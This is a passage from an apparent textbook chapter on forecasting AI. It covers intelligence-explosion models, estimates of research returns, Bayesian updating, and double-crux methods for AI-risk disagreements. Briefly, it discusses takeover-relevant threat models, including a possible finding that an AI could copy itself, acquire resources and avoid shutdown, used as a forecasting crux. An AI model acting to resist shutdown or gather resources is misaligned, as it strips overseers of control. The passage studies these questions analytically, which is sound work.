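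The third premise is that the explosion happens. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creators, and each system can build a successor that is 10% more intelligent again. After 49 generations, the latest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original creators. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led only to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

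Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he still found the thesis plausible. He argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important. He thought an explosion was more likely to fail because people or the machines chose not to continue than because of diminishing returns.

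The proportionality thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If every 10% step takes a year, intelligence grows exponentially at a constant 10% a year. To get a rising growth rate, Chalmers added that the machines would run on ever faster hardware. He quoted Yudkowsky's 1996 version, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work as the researchers experience it. Once the researchers are computers, the doublings take two calendar years, then one year, then six months, and speed becomes infinite within four years. Yudkowsky later dropped the dates he had based on this calculation. It assumes that later doublings need no more work than the first.

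### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that growth would then stay exponential or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than us. That claim is extraordinary, he argues, and requires extraordinary evidence. Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers, so using him as an example also confuses intelligence with design ability.

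Thorstad gives four further reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chips kept to Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 only because research effort rose enormously while research productivity fell eighteenfold.

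Growth may also hit bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Physical constraints matter too, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. If intelligence had risen in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

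The last objection depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings, for example, are built so that a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points with each version improves linearly in rating, while its odds against the original version grow tenfold each time. Chalmers acknowledged that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. An explosion depends on how much a better system adds to AI research, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

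Commenters under Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper answered some of the other objections. One pointed out that standard economic models include strong diminishing returns to innovation and still predict ever faster growth if AI can do most useful work and output can pay for more AI workers. Someone replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, but offered them as one of five reasons for doubt, which a good argument could overcome. Another commenter doubted that the bottlenecks are independent of each other, because a company short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it.

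Both sides accept that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about whether research effort would grow fast enough to make up for it.

### One quantity

That disagreement can be written as an equation. Let A be the level of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model by the economist Charles Jones, which in its usual form gives

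growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, and if it is lower, the extra researchers partly get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With constant effort, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

Now suppose AI systems do the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when better researchers make as much difference to the work as twice as many would. On that definition R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

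growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

The ratio r = λ/β is the usual way to express how growth changes as software improves. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

Take λ = 1 and a first doubling that lasts six months. With β = 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. With β = 1.25, r is 0.8 and each takes 1.19 times as long:

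| Doubling | Months if β = 0.5 | Months if β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 12.0 |
| First ten together | 20 | 148 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. That takes less than two years in one case and more than twelve in the other, although ideas get harder to find in both. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, β is 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

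The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates but not how sharply. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is again 2, but each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71.

### Why the fast case has to stop

With β = 0.5, the doubling times add up to 20.5 months, so under the equation, software becomes infinitely good at that point. To keep to this schedule, researchers would have to complete the 20th doubling in six hours and the 40th in 21 seconds, which is too short to run a useful experiment on a new training method.

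Eth and Davidson give two physical reasons why r must eventually fall. Signals take time to cross a chip, which limits how quickly anyone can put an improvement into effect. A fixed stock of hardware can also run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best. As software approaches that limit, improvements become harder to find, and r falls towards 0.

Accelerating growth can slow down, as Thorstad illustrates with world population. In 1960, researchers fitted an accelerating growth curve to the history of world population and projected an infinite population by 2026. Population grew very fast for a while, but the United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

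Ana and Ben can therefore both give a probability of essentially zero to "AI will speed up without limit". That doesn't help Ben much, because the limit may be very far away. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations while growing up, and the largest AI systems at the time used close to 10²⁶ in training. By that rough comparison, software that merely learned as efficiently as a person would need a hundredth of the computing power, a gain of between six and seven doublings of efficiency.

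### Published estimates of r

We can estimate r from periods when people did the research. If A grows at a steady rate, the rise in effort must exactly balance the rise in difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. This makes r the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, which is the number of times the technology doubled for each doubling of effort.

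Thorstad's own example, Moore's law, gives a surprisingly high value of r. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research effort rose eighteenfold to make up for falling productivity, which is about four doublings, r was about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar figures for hardware, about 7 historically and about 5 for AI chips. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, but far more slowly than the chips improved.

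For software, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on analyses by the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency with data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last line is their own rough calculation. A typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of people in computing grew by about 7%. They consider computer vision the most relevant field, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI also measured effort by counting the people who published papers, which does not account for changes in the average researcher's ability.

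Most of these figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better ways of using a model after its main training. Eth and Davidson allowed for this, and their best guess was about 1 to 4. They then lowered that range to 0.5 to 2, because past progress happened while computing power was growing and their scenario holds it fixed. They put the probability of an explosion driven by software alone at 30% to 60% if people don't prevent it, and hesitated to publish this estimate in case readers took it too seriously.

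To get that probability from the range for r, Ben also has to decide how likely the values within it are. If he considers every value between 0.5 and 2 equally likely, the chance that r exceeds 1 is two-thirds. If he considers halving and doubling equally likely, which is more natural for a ratio, the chance is one-half. He then has to lower the probability to account for obstacles that r leaves out.

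Davidson and Houlden's later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also models the initial jump in speed and the distance to the limits of software. But it relies heavily on the same estimates as Eth and Davidson, so treating the two papers as separate confirmations would count much of the data twice.

Cunningham and colleagues made a simpler estimate by assuming that the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort, including experiments, each triple every year. That gives r = 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown. They also list estimates of efficiency growth as high as tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1.

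### Chips, experiments and time

Limited computing power is the main reason to doubt that r would stay above 1. AI researchers learn by running experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers with no additional chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

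Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers, with a fixed supply of experiments, increases research effort by only 32%. Since 1.32 is about 2^0.4, the effective value of λ drops from 1 to 0.4. With β = 0.5, r drops from 2 to 0.8, and progress in the table's fast column slows down instead of speeding up.

Nobody knows how easily research labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their estimates implied that labour can replace computing power fairly easily under one version of their model but not under the other.

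Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the problem. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And many careful AI researchers could find the bugs in an experiment before running it, and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

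Extrapolation works less well if new methods help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models (about 2.5 times a year) than for small ones (about 1.5 times). Researchers may have kept finding easy improvements because each new generation of hardware let them work at a scale nobody had tried before. With fixed chips, the easy improvements would run out.

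Training also takes time. If the first training run after full automation takes two months and every later run does too, progress can't accelerate beyond a certain point. But companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If each run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months, because 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve the systems.

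Progress may also come in spurts. AI could be very good at improving one part of the software, such as the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already reaches half its maximum efficiency, its efficiency can double only once more. Ana and Ben chose five doublings because a spurt in one part of the software would probably not last that long.

METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two members of Cunningham's group, reviews the evidence for each of these obstacles and finds none of it overwhelming. The note can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

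### Is the loop already strong enough?

People still do part of the research, so doubling the level of software doesn't double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop could already sustain its own acceleration. For that to happen, a rise of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI's abilities, has to increase research effort enough to produce at least one more point.

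Multiplying efficiency by e, about 2.7, raises the index by roughly 6.5 points. With r = 1, each point therefore has to add about 1/6.5, or 15%, to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual effect was probably smaller. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering work. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff who answered a survey estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%, because the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09.

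Cunningham and colleagues say fourfold is very likely too high. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers from the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produce that coding agents alone plausibly more than double their productivity. A doubling would add about 4% per point. But the threshold is just as uncertain. If r is 2.1 instead of 1, each point has to add only about 7%, and the 9% would exceed that. The benefit of each further point also seems to be rising, so a loop that is too weak today may become strong enough later.

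### Three results from autumn 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

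This is strong evidence that one important kind of progress has sped up. It is much weaker evidence for Ana and Ben's premise, because OpenAI also had growing computing power, and because a new method can speed up progress for a year without making the next method easier to find. Something like this may have happened before, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes a speed-up that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. But companies were changing several things at once then, and one of the four measures showed no speed-up.

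The second result concerns experiments. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

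This may be the more useful finding for judging the premise, since it bears directly on the bottleneck. A researcher who needs half as many experiments in effect has twice as many chips. There seems to be room for such savings. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. Contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

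But eight tasks is a small sample, and AI agents had made only small contributions to that contest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, its first good harvest is weak evidence of how much it can pick from the rest of the tree.

The third result points the other way. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them did any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious weakness in a system that had to judge its own successors.

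The test mostly shows that AI systems can't yet do all AI research. Ana and Ben's premise about the explosion supposes that they already do, so the test is more relevant to Ben's earlier premise, that they will be able to by 2045.

### Updating the probability

Bayes' rule turns such judgements into a new probability. Let H be Ana and Ben's premise and E the sevenfold speed-up that METR calculated. Then

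P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H)]

Ben has to estimate how likely E was if H is true and if it is false. He thinks there was a 15% chance that more computing power or a new training method would cause such a speed-up, whatever happens after full automation. AI's own contributions could also have caused it. He puts the chance of that at a further 15% if H is true, because research would then respond strongly to better AI, and at 5% if H is false. So P(E|H) is 0.30 and P(E|not H) is 0.20, and his 0.4 becomes

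0.30 × 0.4 / (0.30 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5

If Ben had forgotten the ordinary explanations, he would have compared 15% with 5% and ended at 67%. A dramatic result can be weak evidence when other causes would often have produced it. If Ana disputes his 5% or his 15%, they can look for evidence about what caused the speed-up.

Ben next considers TasteVal. He would judge its result 1.5 times as likely if H is true than if H is false, had he not already counted the first result. But better models probably helped produce both, so he uses 1.2 instead. His odds rise from 1 to 1.2, a probability of 55%.

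Ben uses Epoch AI's test to update the other premise, that AI systems will be able to do AI research without people by 2045. He had given it a probability of 80%. Poor results in 2026 were almost certain if the premise is false, and still about 90% likely if it is true, since 19 years remain. His odds fall from 4:1 to 3.6:1, which lowers his probability to 78%.

Some evidence that is easier to gather could move Ben further. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If most managers said that twice the researchers would achieve almost nothing without more computing power, Ben might consider that answer four times as likely if H is false as if H is true. His probability for H would then drop from 55% to 23%.

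Ben can't put the 55% directly into his forecast of economic growth, because that forecast used the broader premise that AI progress becomes several times faster, which could come true even if r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9 but the first doubling takes only three days. Software then doubles about 30 times in the first year before progress slows down. They roughly estimated that software was doubling about four times a year when they wrote. If Ben gives such a temporary jump a 20% chance when H is false, and assumes that progress becomes several times faster whenever H is true, the probability of the broader premise is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.64. He then has to reconsider the 0.7 he gave to rapid economic growth, because a burst of progress that fades after a year may not be enough to cause it.

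## Finding the question on which two forecasters differ

So far Ben has chosen the evidence for his premises by himself. To find out why Ana's forecast is higher than his, he needs a question that they would answer differently and whose answer would change either one's conclusion. Such a question is called a crux, and people can argue for hours without finding one.

### The double-crux procedure

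The best-known way to look for cruxes comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes it for two people who disagree about a statement, A. They look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about. The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false, and the person who denies A would accept it on learning that B is true. In Sabien's example, A is that middle-school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes.

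The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete by defining the terms and choosing specific test cases.
3. Look for a double crux. Each person lists their own cruxes alone, and then they compare lists.
4. Imagine that B has come out one way and then the other, and notice whether the conclusion really changes.
5. Repeat with B in place of A, until they reach something they can look up or test.

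Like the method of elimination, the second step sometimes ends the argument, and Sabien counts that as a success. Sabien's handbook version of *Double Crux* retells a story about Sherman Kent at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to use the phrase "serious possibility" in a report, but he then discovered that the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

By the handbook's standard, two people who disagree have succeeded once they accept the same if-then statements, even if they haven't settled whether the conditions are true. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't. They still disagree about uniforms, but they now know to investigate whether uniforms prevent bullying.

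When Sabien wrote the handbook version, nobody had formally studied the method. One reader complained that it encourages people to look for answers in their own heads, and compared one such discussion to people with no medical training arguing about whether a surgeon is cutting correctly when they should be reading a textbook. This is a danger for forecasters, because the crux may be in research that neither has read. Some people also have no single crux. Sabien gives the example of someone with eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough.

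### Putting numbers on a crux

Taken strictly, the conditions on B make A true exactly when B is true. Few forecasts depend so completely on one question, but probabilities let us relax the conditions. Let C be the conclusion and X a possible crux. The equation that Ana used for her indicators then applies:

P(C) = P(C|X) × P(X) + P(C|not X) × P(not X)

Suppose C is that a superintelligence will exist by 2040. X is that, by the end of 2030, a leading AI company will report that AI systems chose, ran and judged every experiment behind its newest model. Ana and Ben give these probabilities:

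| | X | C if X happens | C if X doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

Their probabilities for C follow:

- Ana: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58
- Ben: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.16

Ana and Ben are 42 percentage points apart. If X happens, Ana moves to 70% and Ben to 60%. If it doesn't, they move to 10% and 5%. The gap shrinks to 10 points or less either way, so X is a good crux. They mostly agree about what X would mean for superintelligence but disagree about whether X will happen.

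Each expects the other's probability to change. Ana gives X a probability of 0.8, so she expects Ben to end up, on average, at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 49%. Ben expects Ana to end up at 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22%. Neither expects their own probability to change on average, because it is already an average over the two outcomes.

Now let Y be the event that a novel written by AI wins a major literary prize by the end of 2030. Ana again gives Y a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. Ana would give C a probability of 0.59 if Y happens and 0.54 if it doesn't, and Ben would give 0.20 and 0.15. Their overall probabilities for C are therefore 58% and 16%, as before. Ana and Ben will be 39 points apart on C whether or not Y happens, so Y is a poor crux even though they disagree strongly about it.

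A question can also matter a great deal to both people without explaining their disagreement. Let Z be the event that a war stops most of the world's production of advanced chips by 2030, and suppose Ana and Ben both give it a probability of 0.1. If Z happens, Ana drops to 22% and Ben to 7%, and the gap shrinks to 15 points. If it doesn't, Ana rises to 62% and Ben to 17%, and the gap grows to 45 points. The average gap is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 45 = 42 points, the same as before.

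This isn't a coincidence. Write p for the probability they both give the event, a₁ and a₀ for Ana's probabilities of C with and without it, and b₁ and b₀ for Ben's. As long as Ana's figure stays above Ben's, the average gap afterwards is

p(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p)(a₀ − b₀) = [pa₁ + (1 − p)a₀] − [pb₁ + (1 − p)b₀]

The right-hand side is Ana's present probability minus Ben's. So if they agree about how likely an event is, they can't expect its outcome to bring them closer together. Sabien's requirement that the two people also disagree about B is therefore essential.

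### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to look for their cruxes. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project as an adversarial collaboration, meaning research in which opponents work together. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had eleven domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

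The participants all forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

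The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes overstate the effect of the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their probabilities said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Scholars in other fields also rarely win each other over. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration, about 34% of respondents reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

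Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the two groups moved so little, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position left out that group's own first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. This may matter because Soares proposed the same framing to Carlsmith, and it usually leads to a higher estimate of the risk.

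### Which questions scored best

The institute scored possible cruxes in two ways. A question's value of information is how much its answer would change one person's belief, on average. Its value of discrimination is how much the answer would change the difference between two people's beliefs. Some questions score well on the first measure but would widen the disagreement. For example, if a safety test caught a dangerous model just before release, a concerned forecaster might become more worried, while a sceptic might take it as evidence that safeguards work.

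We can measure the value of information in bits. An event with probability p carries an uncertainty of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and an event with a 25% probability has 0.81 bits. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who assigns a 25% probability to catastrophe and finds a question with a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would lower that person's probability of catastrophe to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The average uncertainty afterwards is 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.77 bits. The question therefore removes about 0.04 bits on average, or 5% of the 0.81 bits that learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove.

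For at least half of the people in each group, some question resolving by 2030 was worth at least 5–10% as much as the oracle's answer. By comparison, X is worth about 19% to Ana, and the question about the prize-winning novel is worth about 0.1%.

The best question for narrowing the disagreement between the sceptical and concerned groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Most sceptics didn't find theoretical arguments for AI risk persuasive, but a demonstration would have made them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if years of further progress produced no such finding.

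Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of forecasters, one from each group, by only about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.48.

The groups' other leading cruxes had little in common. The concerned group's were mostly about whether research could make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, though people often discuss them.

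The 5% figure depends partly on measuring the gap in percentage points. If the sceptics multiplied their probability by ten, from 0.12% to 1.2%, they would close only about one point of a gap of roughly 20. But the ratio of the concerned group's odds of catastrophe to the sceptics' odds would fall from about 208 to about 21. A question could therefore change the sceptics' view substantially and still score poorly in percentage points.

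The figure also covers only one question. Several answers together might close more of the gap, but the institute didn't ask how people would respond to combinations. We can't add up the individual effects, because many of the answers share causes.

### Where the two groups parted

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that different expectations about events before 2030 explained little of the disagreement, at least for the events they examined. The groups also gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants.

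If the catastrophe requires very capable AI, we can use the chain rule to find where the two groups disagree. Given that the AI arrives, the concerned group's probability of catastrophe is about 0.20/0.88, or 23%, and the sceptics' is about 0.0012/0.90, or 0.13%. These figures are rough because they combine medians, but they imply that almost all the disagreement is about what happens after such AI exists.

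The groups disagreed widely about how long that period would last. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their probabilities of a bad outcome were closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group's median was then 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Many sceptics expected serious trouble eventually but thought it would come slowly.

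If Ana and Ben both expect AI to take over most AI research, they would waste time arguing about next year's test scores. They should look for a question they disagree on about what happens once AI does most of the research, though it may not be answered by 2030.

Careful interviews can produce better questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them experts on AI and existential risk, to find events that would change their forecasts. Eight superforecasters then estimated how informative the resulting questions were. By their estimates, the average question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Eight judges is a small number, and if the popular questions were uninformative, questions nine times as informative may still not help much.

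### What podcast guests disagree about

The institute's 22 participants spent weeks looking for their cruxes. Language models can now search for cruxes in what people have already said in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used models to analyse the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews, many with technologists and scientists. They covered nearly all of the 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026, and extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, with the premises behind each.

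They sorted the premises into five types:

- definitional: what a word means or covers
- factual: what is or was the case
- forecast: what will happen
- causal: what leads to what
- evaluative: what is good or bad

Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed. They labeled a clash a root if it didn't depend on another clash.

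One pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers fears of catastrophe overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The models listed seven differences between them, four of which depended on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. For example, LeCun argues that engineers will make AI safer by improving it step by step, as they did with jet engines, but this argument is much weaker if AI improves suddenly.

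The results for the three topics that Koçak and colleagues studied in this way were:

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pairs that really contradict each other | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Causal roots | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast roots | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual roots | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative roots | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
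| Definitional roots | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

In disagreements about existential risk, causal and forecast premises make up about two-thirds of the roots. Definitions make up 4.0%, slightly below the 5.5% we would expect if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it. This is evidence against the view that such debates are mostly about the meanings of words.

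This result is consistent with the finding that the argument over whether the singularity had begun was largely about definitions. "Singularity" has at least nine meanings, whereas people can disagree about extinction while agreeing on what the word means. How much of a dispute is about definitions therefore depends on the claim.

The 4.0% could also be too low. The models had to infer 39.7% of the definitional premises because speakers left them unstated, compared with about 9% of the factual premises. If both speakers take the meaning of "control" for granted, a model may miss that they mean different things and record a causal disagreement instead.

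Many of the opposed pairs don't contradict each other, which suggests another way people talk past each other. An optimist might say that AI companions relieve loneliness among isolated people, while a pessimist might say that they draw other people away from human partners. Someone can believe both claims, so the optimist and the pessimist may not disagree at all. They may be using words the same way but talking about different effects.

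Even if all the non-contradicting pairs on existential risk came from confusion over words, verbal disputes would make up only about a fifth of the total. Those pairs are 18% of all pairs, and 4% of the roots in the remaining pairs are definitions, so the share is 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.04 = 0.21. This figure leaves out any differences in definition that the models did not detect.

### How far to trust the podcast results

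To check the models' work, two doctoral students first extracted the arguments from 30 interview summaries themselves. They then reviewed the 200 chains of reasoning that the models had extracted from the same summaries. They accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. In an earlier round, before Koçak and colleagues improved the system, at least one student had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains.

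But the students checked only whether the models had extracted the arguments correctly. The main evidence for the later step, finding where two arguments clash, is agreement among the models. On existential risk, the first two models both found the clash in 74% of cases and located it in exactly the same premises in 60%. When they found the same clash, they agreed on its type about 85% of the time.

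The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy shows how uncertain the counts are. One of its three roots is whether well-behaved AI systems could make failures recoverable, which the models classed as causal. Another is whether the history of countermeasures applies to AI, which they classed as factual. In both, one of LeCun's premises conflicts with Yampolskiy's premise that an existential risk allows no second chance. Another reader might count them as one disagreement and call it causal.

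The counts also don't measure how much each difference matters. If Ana and Ben have four root differences and only one is over a definition, that one could still account for 60 of the 70 percentage points between their headline probabilities. Podcast guests rarely give conditional probabilities, so we can't calculate how much any of their premises changes a forecast.

We also can't infer from a podcast what other people think. One host chose the guests, and the guests may leave out their strongest private reasons or offer ones they think will persuade listeners. Most of the paired guests never debated each other, and in a real conversation they might have conceded some points or found new ones to dispute. The 9,182 pairs on existential risk come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so they provide less evidence than 9,182 independent pairs would, though Koçak and colleagues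 allowed for this when they calculated their margins of error.

### Naming a crux in advance

Sabien's third step relies on people knowing what would change their minds. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether language models can identify what would change their own forecasts. They had a model forecast the same event many times and looked for cruxes, which they defined as assumptions that varied between the forecasts and could have changed the conclusion. Under this definition, a single forecaster can have cruxes.

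The study used 59 games from an American college basketball tournament and 15 events from Metaculus. For each game, a model first read all the scouting reports and predicted the cruxes. It then wrote nine forecasts from the same set of reports. Finally, a model compared the forecasts in pairs and listed the factual questions on which each pair took opposite sides.

The model predicted the cruxes poorly. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, it expected the forecasts to differ on whether free throws would be decisive, but one actual crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a particular earlier game.

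To measure how well the models' predicted cruxes matched the actual ones, Reber and colleagues grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and counted the groups that contained both kinds. They then shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels at random and counted again. The original labels produced fewer matches than the shuffled ones.

The predictions may have done worse than chance partly because of a difference in style. If predicted cruxes tend to be general and actual ones specific, each kind will mostly be grouped with its own, and shuffling the labels will create more matches. Reber and colleagues got the same result with three definitions of similarity, which makes it less likely that style explains everything. They also used small models for much of the work, so larger ones might do better.

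Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast worked better but missed many of them. Two forecasts of a basketball game yielded about four distinct cruxes, and nine yielded about 28. Ana could try something similar by writing her forecast several times, weeks apart, without looking at the earlier versions. Any assumption that keeps changing and alters her answer is worth investigating. The experiment tested only models, so we don't know whether people are better at predicting their own cruxes.

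Reber and colleagues also cite CruxBench, a test by Dai and colleagues that scores a model's proposed crux by how far the answer moves the price on a prediction market. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that chose the moment of resolution at random. Both scores are far below the 1 bit of uncertainty in a coin toss. Ana and Ben can use a model to suggest questions, but they should estimate the conditional probabilities themselves before deciding that a question is a crux.

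### How much to trust a long argument

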